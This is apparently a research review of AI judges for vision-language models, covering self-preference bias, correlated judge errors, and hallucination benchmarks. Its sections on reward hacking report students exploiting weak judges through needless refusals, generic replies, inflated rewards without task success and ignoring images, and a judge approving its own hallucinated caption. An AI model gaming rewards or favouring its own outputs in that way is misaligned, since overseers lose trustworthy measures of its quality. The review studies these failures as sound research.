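### Do multimodal judges favor their own family?

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores.

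Averages of these scores combine the judge's strictness, the quality of the captions, and any favoritism toward their writer. To isolate favoritism, Koyama and colleagues put all judges' scores on the same scale and compared the 12 judges' scores for each writer. A model's self-preference is how many standard deviations higher it scores its own captions than the average judge does. It was positive for all 12 models, with and without the reference captions.

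They also built an ensemble of five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. The five were GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2. These are some of the results without reference captions:

| Caption writer | Scored by itself | Scored by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 0.18 |
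| InternVL2.5 8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |

The scale is relative, so a high number doesn't mean a large bonus. With 12 judges the value can't go much above 3.3, and InternVL2.5's 3.03 means that almost no other judge scored its captions the way it did. If the other 11 judges agreed closely, a small difference in the raw scores would be enough to produce that value.

One caption shows how self-preference can hide a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some pieces of wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score. Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, above its average of 0.761 for its own captions, so it would have approved the errors if used as a labeler.

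Preference within families was less consistent. Among four models built on Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its training data. Koyama and colleagues think this is the reason, but they didn't test the connector or the data separately. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, so models from different developers can still have similar preferences.

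The ensemble removed most of the self-preference but was not clearly a better judge, so self-preference and overall error rate are evidently separate problems. The ensemble's agreement with human ratings was 56.4 on one benchmark and 59.0 on another, compared with 56.1 and 61.5 for GPT-4o alone.

Studies of text judges that control better for quality show similar preferences. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human raters and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the model writing the answers fixed and changed only the judge. In each of four open model families, a judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did.

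Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in same-family answers as to those in other answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, so judges may partly be rewarding text that resembles their own.

When one student wrote both answers, a judge's preference for a particular writer mostly cancels out, but its preference for predictable text doesn't. If only one answer mentions a nonexistent fork beside the broccoli, the fork may make that answer more predictable to any model trained on many meal captions. The judge would then have the same bias that made the student invent the fork. None of these studies tested this on pairs from a single student.

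### Why self-feedback works anyway

Training OmniLMM on its own feedback greatly reduced its hallucinations, even though the student and the judge were the same model and, by the blind-spot argument, should have shared every error.

The overlap that matters is between the false claims a model writes and the false claims a judge accepts, and these differ even when the same model does both. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model wrote a long caption that mentioned a dining table and a potted plant that weren't in the image. When asked directly whether each was there, it answered "No" both times. In the example of the 100 false claims, these two claims would be among the 60 that the judge rejects.

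If a model rejects 60 of its 100 false claims when asked about them, self-feedback can remove those 60 but then has nothing left to correct. This is consistent with the shrinking gains over repeated rounds. The model confirms the other 40 when asked, so a different judge is better only if it rejects some of them. A weaker judge might accept all 40 and other false claims too. Measures such as CAPA compare two models on the same questions, so they can overstate shared blind spots when the student writes descriptions and the judge checks single claims.

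### Changing the judge

Nam and Jeong also replaced their usual judge, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, while keeping the rest of their method and the student, LLaVA-1.5 7B, the same. Qwen3-VL 30B made the same selections 98.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 95.8% of the time. The resulting students were also much alike:

| Judge | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | MMVP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 9.6% | 30.6% |
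| Qwen3-VL 30B | 9.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.6% | 27.3% |

Nam and Jeong conclude that the bias of any one judge has little effect on the method. That seems right, but three judges with the same blind spots would also agree with one another. Swapping judges therefore rules out errors peculiar to Qwen2.5-VL 72B, but not errors all three share. None of the judges comes from the student's family, so the experiment can't show whether a LLaVA judge would have done worse. Testing that would require comparing two equally accurate judges, one related to the student and one not.

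Object detectors are a bigger change, because they don't write captions. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using them because a correction from inside the same system can preserve the bias that caused the error. In Nam and Jeong's comparison, the student trained with SENTINEL's detectors hallucinated in 5.3% of its Object HalBench answers, against 8.6% for the student trained on LLaVA-NeXT's claim checks. It also kept the original model's CV-Bench score, while the other student's score fell sharply.

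The two methods use different training data and build their pairs differently, so the detectors may not account for all of the improvement. Object HalBench also counts only objects, which are what a detector checks. A detector is little help if the student gets a color wrong, misreads a sign or describes events in the wrong order. Detectors also have their own priors. The same paper warns that background textures and objects that often appear together can trigger false detections, so a detector may also report a chair beside a dining table when there isn't one.

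### Adding more judges

If one judge has blind spots, several judges might cover for one another. How much they add depends on how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates this for text judges with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. The result is the number of independent judges that would provide about as much information as the panel. It falls from $k$ with no correlation to 1 with perfect correlation, and it can't exceed $1/\bar\phi$ however many judges are on the panel.

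Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

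Part of this correlation may come from the choice of questions. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. Models that all give the same answer as a large minority of people are therefore counted as sharing an error.

Other panels lost independence too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of text answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for e-commerce. The last three rows of this table are from Hossain and colleagues:

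| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| E-commerce labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | – |
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading proprietary and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were the most accurate and also the most alike. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Wrong reference labels may account for some of this, since all judges that answer a mislabeled pair correctly appear to make the same error. When judges are right more than 90% of the time, even a few wrong labels have a large effect on the correlation.

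Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent information, but the three strong judges alone were slightly more accurate. The benefit of using judges from different model families also varies. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage on these answer pairs but did find one on another dataset.

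In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) used five vision-language judges from four model families to mark hallucinations in answers about images, and trained four of them on different samples to make their errors less alike. The text that at least two judges marked matched human annotations better than the text any single judge marked, by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 in all four languages tested. Adding classifiers that read the internal states of Qwen3-VL models didn't help, because they made many of the same errors as the judges.

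The rule for combining verdicts affects shared errors more than the number of judges does. Suppose one judge accepts 40 false claims and a second accepts only 20 of them. Rejecting every claim that either judge rejects leaves 20 false claims, while a majority vote among three judges leaves every false claim that any two of them accept. The stricter rule also rejects more true claims. If two judges each wrongly reject 10% of true claims, independently, together they reject 19%. In Ehsan and colleagues' tests, keeping everything that even one judge had marked agreed less well with people than requiring two judges to mark it.

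There is less evidence on using panels of models as labelers. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) makes preference pairs from the consensus of several open models. On a version of MMHal-Bench, training on these pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate only from 58% to 56%, while SENTINEL's detectors lowered it to 54%. The benchmark has 96 questions, so each two-point difference is about two answers.

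A panel of judges can't reveal an error that all its members make. To find such errors, Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which people can create by checking claims that the judge has accepted. Suppose a student makes 900 true and 100 false claims, and the judge accepts 810 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. About 4.7% of the accepted claims are then false, and a person who checked 200 of them would expect to find nine or ten false claims. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

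## What happens when training pushes against a weak judge?

When a weak judge can no longer tell the student's better answers from its worse ones, further training makes little difference. If the judge scores the worse answers higher, training raises the student's scores while the real quality of its answers falls. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the judge's scores without making the student better at the task.

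Whether a judge helps, caps or misleads depends on how its scores relate to quality among the answers the student currently gives. Let $r$ be the judge's score and $q$ the true quality of an answer. If a small training step of size $\eta$ changes each answer's probability in proportion to $e^{\eta r}$, then at the start of the step

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\eta}=\operatorname{Cov}(r,q),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\eta}=\operatorname{Var}(r).$$

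Average quality rises if the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with higher scores tend to be better. It falls if the covariance is negative, meaning that they tend to be worse, and stays the same if the covariance is zero. But the average score rises in all three cases as long as the scores vary, so a rising score is not evidence that the answers are improving.

A judge that helps early in training can mislead later, even if the judge itself doesn't change. At first, the student's descriptions may differ mainly in obvious fabrications, which the judge rejects. Once those are gone, the descriptions may differ mainly in how much they include, and Zou and colleagues found that judges tend to favor the fuller answer. If the fuller answers also contain more errors that the judge misses, the covariance becomes negative.

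A judge that gives every answer the same score is the extreme case of a cap. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that such a judge adds nothing to the ranking within a GRPO group. If the judge is the only source of reward, every advantage is zero and the student stops learning.

The clearest case of a misleading judge comes from robotics. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model judging success from video. The model often labeled the task complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five runs, the reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

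In one test in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a judge learned to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images. When this judge then picked among the model's captions, it favored the ones with more hallucinations in every setting tested. It had probably learned differences other than accuracy, since human and model captions also differ in length and style.

Average quality can also improve while one kind of error becomes more frequent. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose overall success rate rose during training while a specific failure became more common. Similarly, a student model could invent fewer objects but get more colors wrong, and a single overall score would not show the increase in color errors.

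### How hard each training method pushes

Suppose 1% of a student's answers have a certain flaw, and the judge always prefers an answer with the flaw to one without it. About 2% of pairs then contain a flawed answer. If one round of training taught the student to reproduce the judge's choices exactly, the flaw would appear in 2% of its answers. After $n$ such rounds, the share would be

$$1-0.99^{2^n},$$

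which is 15% after four rounds and 72% after seven. Real training doesn't copy the judge's choices this exactly, but repetition can still make a rare flaw common.

One round of DPO on fixed pairs applies the least pressure, because the judge never scores answers the student gives after training starts. The student can learn the judge's existing preferences from the pairs, but it gets no reward for finding new weaknesses in the judge. However, it can overfit to pairs that no longer match its answers, as *IRIS* (2026) notes. DPO can also still lead to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), concludes that methods like DPO also reduce true quality if they move the student too far from its reference model.

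When training runs for several rounds, the judge scores new answers in each round, so its preferences can compound. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a text model that puts another model's internal states into words. Most of the gains came in the first few rounds, but the outputs became more repetitive with each round, so the researchers chose the version that did best on separate validation data instead of the last one.

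Best-of-N selection can push as hard as several rounds of training. In the example above, picking the best of 16 answers also yields the flaw 15% of the time. But selection doesn't change the student, so the rate returns to 1% when selection stops. Selection also can't produce an answer the student never gives.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the best of 16 images from a text-to-image model, as picked by a vision-language model, with a single image from a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning. For prompts that specified where objects should be, people found a correct image among eight of the original model's images only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained version was correct 92% of the time.

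Across all prompts, people scored the selected images 5.5 percentage points lower than the trained version's images. An evaluator based on another vision-language model showed no gap, because it accepted more of the mistakes made by the model that selected the images. An evaluator based on an object detector, like the training reward, showed a gap almost twice as large as the one in the human scores. Compared with people, each automatic evaluator therefore favored the method that had relied on a similar judge.

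Online reinforcement learning can put the most pressure on a weak judge, since it may involve hundreds of updates, each with newly scored answers. Once the student produces a flaw that scores well, training makes it more common, and the student then produces more variations of it. The KL penalty, whose strength is set by $\beta$, is the main limit on this process. In the older objective that DPO simplifies, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of an answer with score $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If a flaw adds 0.5 to the score and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, which takes it from 1% of answers to 60%. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it would reach only 11%.

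*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports one such run, in a text model trained on medical questions. The training score and an independent score rose together until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. The training score then kept climbing to 72% while the independent score fell, and at step 600 the model was worse than at step 240.

### Reward hacking in models that read images

The most detailed experiments on vision-language models are those of Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. All students first learned from example answers and then trained with GRPO on one of three automatic rewards:

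- The outcome-only reward considers whether the student refused and whether the question was labeled risky.
- The answer-aware reward also counts how many words of a reference answer the student used.
- The evidence-aware reward adds points for words from a prepared list of what the image shows, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

None of these rewards involves looking at the image during training. The outcome-only reward is also easy to exploit. It gives 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it, but only 1.5 for answering a harmless question and −1.5 for refusing it. A student that is unsure whether a question is risky scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third. Any answer to a harmless question gets 1.5 points, minus 0.01 per word and plus 0.1 if it is longer than five words, so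 a wrong six-word answer scores higher (1.54) than a correct 100-word answer (0.60).

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL 235B, scored the student's responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. It also classified the trained student's responses, and the hacking rate is the share it labeled as needless refusals, generic replies or similar failures.

| Student | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, evidence-aware | Average change, answer-aware | Responses that got worse, answer-aware |
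|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger students exploited the outcome-only reward less often, but training on it still made them worse. At 32B, 54.9% of responses scored lower than before training, and the average change was −0.64. With the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at every size, though barely at 8B, and at least a quarter of responses still got worse.

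Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether training creates failures or just leaves old ones in place. Their measure, the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR), covers only questions on which the reward went up:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[\text{trained response is a failure}\;\big|\;r(\text{trained})>r(\text{before})\big]$$

In several settings the NRFR was higher than the overall hacking rate, which the paper interprets as evidence that training creates new failures. But the formula doesn't check whether the earlier response was also a failure. If training only shortened a needless refusal, the reward would rise and the refusal would count toward the NRFR. A high NRFR shows that gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses, but the before-and-after scores are better evidence that training did harm.

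All these figures depend on the 235B evaluator, which is from the same model family as the students and may share their blind spots. It can probably recognize needless refusals reliably, but may be less reliable at detecting invented visual details.

Adding the word list raised the hacking rate above that of the answer-aware reward at every size, though only by 7 to 11 of the 320 test responses. A student can earn the word list's extra points by naming objects from the image without using them in its answer.

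On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list by having Qwen3-VL 235B judge whether the image supported the answer. The hacking rate was 8.5%, down from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. They conclude that checking visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the two tests used different tasks as well as different checks. They also used the same model as the training judge and as an evaluator, so its errors could go unnoticed. The model is also too large to count as a weak judge.

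The training algorithm also affects the failure rate. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, most other responses earned −1, and the evaluator classified 48% to 53% of responses as failures after GRPO. The rate was 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one of eight responses earns 5 and the rest earn −1, the high-scoring response has an advantage of 6 under RLOO but only about 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can amplify noise when scores are close but here limits the effect of an extreme reward.

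Shortcuts also appear in commercial development. When the Qwen team trained models to use tools while reasoning about images, the models tended to make a single tool call regardless of what the task required, because that was enough to satisfy the other rewards, so the team added a reward for making a suitable number of calls.

### Rewards that rise without the image

An accurate reward doesn't guarantee that the student learns from images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL 3B on geometry problems with known answers. In some runs they replaced every training image with a plain gray one, then tested the students with real images. Accuracy started at 17.5% and rose 23.8 percentage points after normal training, compared with 12.5 points after training on gray images. For the 7B model, training on gray images produced 78% of the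 normal gain.

Gray-image training still produced about half of the normal gain on questions that the original model already answered readably, so learning the answer format doesn't explain the result. The students also needed the images at test time, since no group gained more than 5 points without them. Training apparently improved how the students used the visual information they could already extract, without helping them extract more.

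Long training on real images weakened one visual skill. Ye and colleagues trained two students for 400 steps, updating the image encoder as well. Accuracy on the geometry problems rose to about 44% and 45%, but accuracy on a test of finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% before training to about 41% in both runs.

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked a similar change in Qwen3-VL 8B as it learned to answer questions about videos. Xu shuffled the frames of each test video and measured how often the answer stayed the same. This share was 75% to 78% until about training step 16, then jumped to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed showed nearly the same jump. Some unchanged answers are legitimate because individual frames can be enough, but the sudden rise suggests that the model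 came to rely less on the order of events.

Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling:

$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and shuffling doesn't change it. With $\lambda$ at 0, 1 and 2, the share of answers unchanged by shuffling settled at 91%, 67% and 48%. Accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% to 55%. Xu suggests that the penalty mostly removed correct guesses made without watching.

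The formula allows another explanation, because with $\lambda=1$ a correct answer that doesn't depend on frame order earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The student could therefore raise its reward by getting such questions wrong. The penalty and the test also use the same kind of shuffling, so a better test score doesn't prove that the student watches more carefully.

### How well the defences work

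Reference answers make a reward harder to exploit. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, switching from the outcome-only reward to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate by 5 to 17 percentage points. Some of the drop may be due to a simultaneous change in the points for refusing and answering.

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *CapRL++* that students learn to exploit judges' preferences for long or short captions. They replace the judge's opinion with multiple-choice questions that have known answers. A language model that can't see the image answers them from the caption alone, and its accuracy is the reward. A student could still cover more questions by writing very long captions, so captions lose points for length after 2,048 tokens. As in Vision-SR1, the reward doesn't penalize false details that no question asks about.

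The gray-image results show that known answers aren't enough if the student can improve without using the image. Ye and colleagues therefore built plots with questions that require finding a point from a description, such as the one with the smallest y-coordinate. Training on these raised a 7B student's accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison after 30 steps, training on gray images produced almost none of the gain, and adding a caption that revealed the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds. This is strong evidence for requiring the image, but the program that generated the plots also supplied every correct answer, which isn't possible for ordinary photographs.

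Separate rewards for perception and reasoning address a different problem. When a student reads a diagram correctly but makes a mistake in the calculation, a reward for the final answer penalizes both perception and reasoning. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) also ask the student simple questions about the image, such as what length a diagram gives for a line. These answers determine the updates to the image encoder, while the final answer determines the updates to the connector and language model.

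The method averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks at 3B, compared with 35.2% for ordinary GRPO, and 44.0% compared with 42.0% at 7B. Applying the same objectives to every part of the 3B model gave only 34.0%, so directing each reward to the right part seems to matter. The questions came with correct answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna helped prepare them, so these results don't show that a weak judge could provide the perception reward.

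The strongest evidence for refreshing the judge comes from text. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used Qwen3 8B as both student and judge for short stories, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 in the role of a human expert. They measured progress as a share of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores:

| Judge | Share of the possible gain | Expert assessments needed, compared with direct training |
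|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped at its best point | 8% | Only for finding that point |
| New instructions based on expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fresh expert feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |

In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans. Training with the original judge achieved 39% of the possible gain, while training with a fine-tuned judge achieved all of it with a tenth of the expert assessments. Judges fine-tuned on the expert's scores without its written reasons were much easier to exploit.

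*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* offers some support from images as well. It describes retraining a small judge on the student's own captions, with automatic checkers labeling the errors. Selecting captions with the retrained judge reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, even though the judge scored lower than before on every reward benchmark. Matching the judge to the student's current mistakes apparently mattered more than the judge's general accuracy.

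A model can also learn to answer and judge at the same time. *SPARK* (2025) does this by turning the student's attempts at problems with checkable answers into training examples for judging. The checkable answers provide outside information. Wang and colleagues warn that without such information, a student and judge that adapt to each other can settle on the same shortcuts.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead corrected their robot's judge before training began. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions, using a few demonstrations labeled with the moment of success. The procedure weighted avoiding false approvals 100 times as heavily as recognizing true successes. This makes sense because a student can learn to trigger false approvals during training, while missed successes mostly slow its learning. The new instructions improved learning in simulation and also worked on a real robot.

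Early stopping prevents damage but doesn't raise the limit on what a weak judge can achieve. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the original judges achieved only 8% and 39% even though the expert checked progress every 50 to 100 steps and training stopped once quality fell. These checks have to come from a source other than the judge, because the judge's own score may keep rising as quality falls.

Safeguards also have to start early. Ye and Benton found it difficult to undo the damage once a student had begun exploiting the judge. Similarly, Xu found that the shuffling penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers to 60% when it began before the sudden jump, but left it at 78% to 88% when it began afterward. A check can also miss a loss in a skill it doesn't measure. In the 400-step geometry runs, the students' ability to find named points was below its starting level from step 200 onward,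 while their benchmark scores remained far above where they started.

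## Do lower hallucination scores mean that the models see better?

Better vision explains part of the drop in hallucination scores. After training on feedback, models make fewer false statements about images, but they also tend to name fewer of the objects that are present, and most hallucination benchmarks reward both changes. For the best-tested model, Yu and colleagues' version of LLaVA-1.5 7B, about 40% of the improvement on MSCOCO photographs remains when models are compared at equal object coverage. Less remains for three other trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B.

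### How a caption can score better by saying less

Suppose a photograph shows a woman, a handbag, a bicycle and a dog. A model writes, "A woman with a handbag stands next to a bicycle, and a dog lies under a bench." There is no bench, so one of the five objects mentioned is false and CHAIR_i is 20%. Here is how that caption compares with two others:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | False | CHAIR_i | Coverage | F1 |
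|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caption above | 5 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 89% |
| "A woman stands next to a bicycle." | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| The first caption, plus "The woman smiles at the dog, and the bicycle leans toward the woman." | 9 | 1 | 11% | 100% | 89% |

The short caption gets a perfect CHAIR_i although it leaves out half of the objects. The long caption's CHAIR_i falls by nearly half when it mentions the same objects again, because CHAIR_i counts every mention. Lee found that in captions from LLaVA-1.5 and its trained versions, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated a kind of object the caption had already named.

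The F1 score is harder to improve in these ways. It counts each kind of object once and combines precision $P$, the share of named objects that are present, with coverage $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

### What four trained models leave out

Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B trained on preference pairs. RLAIF-V is the student model from Yu and colleagues, and CSR is the one from Zhou and colleagues. CHAIR-DPO was trained with a reward based on CHAIR itself, and HA-DPO was trained to reject answers into which its developers had inserted hallucinations. Each model described the same 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail.

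| Model | CHAIR_i | Coverage | F1 | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 84 | 2.8 |

All four models hallucinated less, but they also covered less of what the photographs showed. None of the changes in F1 is statistically significant on this set, but on a second set of 500 photographs CSR's F1 was significantly worse than the original model's.

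Training may have helped even though F1 didn't change, because F1 penalizes missing and invented objects about equally. Lee's figures imply that RLAIF-V's captions each name about 0.7 fewer kinds of object that aren't in the image than the original model's do, and about 0.35 fewer kinds that are. Someone who needs accurate descriptions may well accept that tradeoff. But if the original model could get much the same result by ending its captions sooner, the training would have added little.

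### Comparing models at equal coverage

A model finishes an answer by producing a special end token. Adding a constant $b$ to that token's score at every step makes the model stop earlier. Lee used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, so the effect of $b$ follows from the original caption without generating a new one. The model stops at the first step $t$ where

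$$\ell_t(\text{end})+b\;\ge\;\max_{v\neq\text{end}}\ell_t(v),$$

and $\ell_t(v)$ is the log-probability of token $v$ at that step. Raising $b$ gradually gives a curve that shows how much the original model hallucinates at each level of coverage.

Lee then compared each trained model with the point on this curve that has the same coverage. If $H$ is the hallucination rate and $S(R)$ is the original model's rate when it stops early enough to have coverage $R$, the total gain, the gain at equal coverage and the share that stopping reproduces are

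$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{trained}},\qquad \Delta_S=S(R_{\text{trained}})-H_{\text{trained}},\qquad s=1-\frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}.$$

RLAIF-V lowered CHAIR_i by 11.0 points, from 14.4% to 3.4%. Stopping the original model early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage lowered CHAIR_i to about 7.7% without any training. Early stopping therefore reproduces 61% of the reduction, leaving 4.3 points that it does not reproduce. Lee chose $b$ on half of the photographs and measured the result on the other half to avoid tuning on the test images.

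| Model | Gain in CHAIR_i | Gain at equal coverage | Share from stopping | Share on the second set | Share on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 | 86% | 74% | 103% |

HA-DPO's total gain was only 2.3 points, too small to reliably estimate the share that remained at equal coverage, where there was no measurable gain. On the second set, RLAIF-V kept 5.0 points at equal coverage, CHAIR-DPO kept 4.6 and CSR kept 2.5. CHAIR-DPO and RLAIF-V are practically tied on total gain, but RLAIF-V keeps significantly more at equal coverage on the first set and on AMBER.

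RLAIF-V did much better on AMBER, where its coverage fell by only 1.8 points, from 51.8% to 50.0%. Early stopping therefore explains only 6% to 37% of its gain there. Lee doesn't establish why coverage fell so much less than on MSCOCO, but the AMBER result is still good evidence that this student improved in a way the original model can't match just by stopping early.

Comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of this. When Lee matched the number of words instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced only 0% to 24% of the gains. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's, so matching their length leaves nothing to cut. The trained models continue their captions with text that names no new objects. The length filter that Yu and colleagues applied to their preference pairs has the same limitation.

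### Do the trained models still detect the missing objects?

Lack of space doesn't explain why the trained models leave objects out. When Lee lowered the score of the end token to make them write more, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost coverage on MSCOCO, and 94% to 96% of the added object mentions repeated objects already in the caption. Early stopping is thus a way to measure the gain, but it doesn't describe what the training changed.

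The original model's captions named about half of the objects that these three models missed. To recover some of them, Lee appended a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" whenever the original model had mentioned an object with high confidence and the trained model had not. On the second set of photographs, this restored RLAIF-V's coverage to 79.2%, close to the original model's 80.1%. Of the distinct objects named, 21.6% were false, compared with 26.9% for the original model. The improvement is modest, and more than half of the appended objects were false.

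Another of Lee's tests checks more directly whether the student uses the image. Lee took the original model's captions and measured how much training had changed the probability of each object word. RLAIF-V made words for objects that weren't in the photograph about 1,000 times less likely on average, and words for objects that were in it about 15 times less likely. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, so the difference depends on what is in the image.

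The other three models showed only small differences between true and false objects, and those differences did not grow when the model had the right photograph. Of the four, only RLAIF-V shows clear signs that it learned to use the image better. The 15-fold drop for true objects also fits RLAIF-V's loss of coverage, since the model seems to have become more cautious about objects in general.

Asking the original model for a brief description reproduced 31% of RLAIF-V's gain on AMBER, compared with 20% for early stopping. Even the gains at equal coverage may therefore overstate how much training improved the models.

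These results all come from one model released in 2023, with one prompt and greedy decoding. They cover only which objects a caption names, so they don't show whether training made the models more accurate about colors, positions or actions. Lee also didn't test OmniLMM, the main example of self-feedback.

### Methods without feedback have the same problem

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that reduce hallucination by changing how a model generates text, without training on preferences. On LLaVA-NeXT 7B, methods with lower hallucination rates also tended to have lower coverage, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Each correlation rests on only seven points, and two of the methods kept their coverage on CHAIR.

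Lower hallucination also didn't carry over to other visual skills. Fazli and colleagues measured fine-grained perception on MMStar for every combination of the six methods and three models. Only 2 of the 18 combinations gained more than one percentage point, and most got worse.

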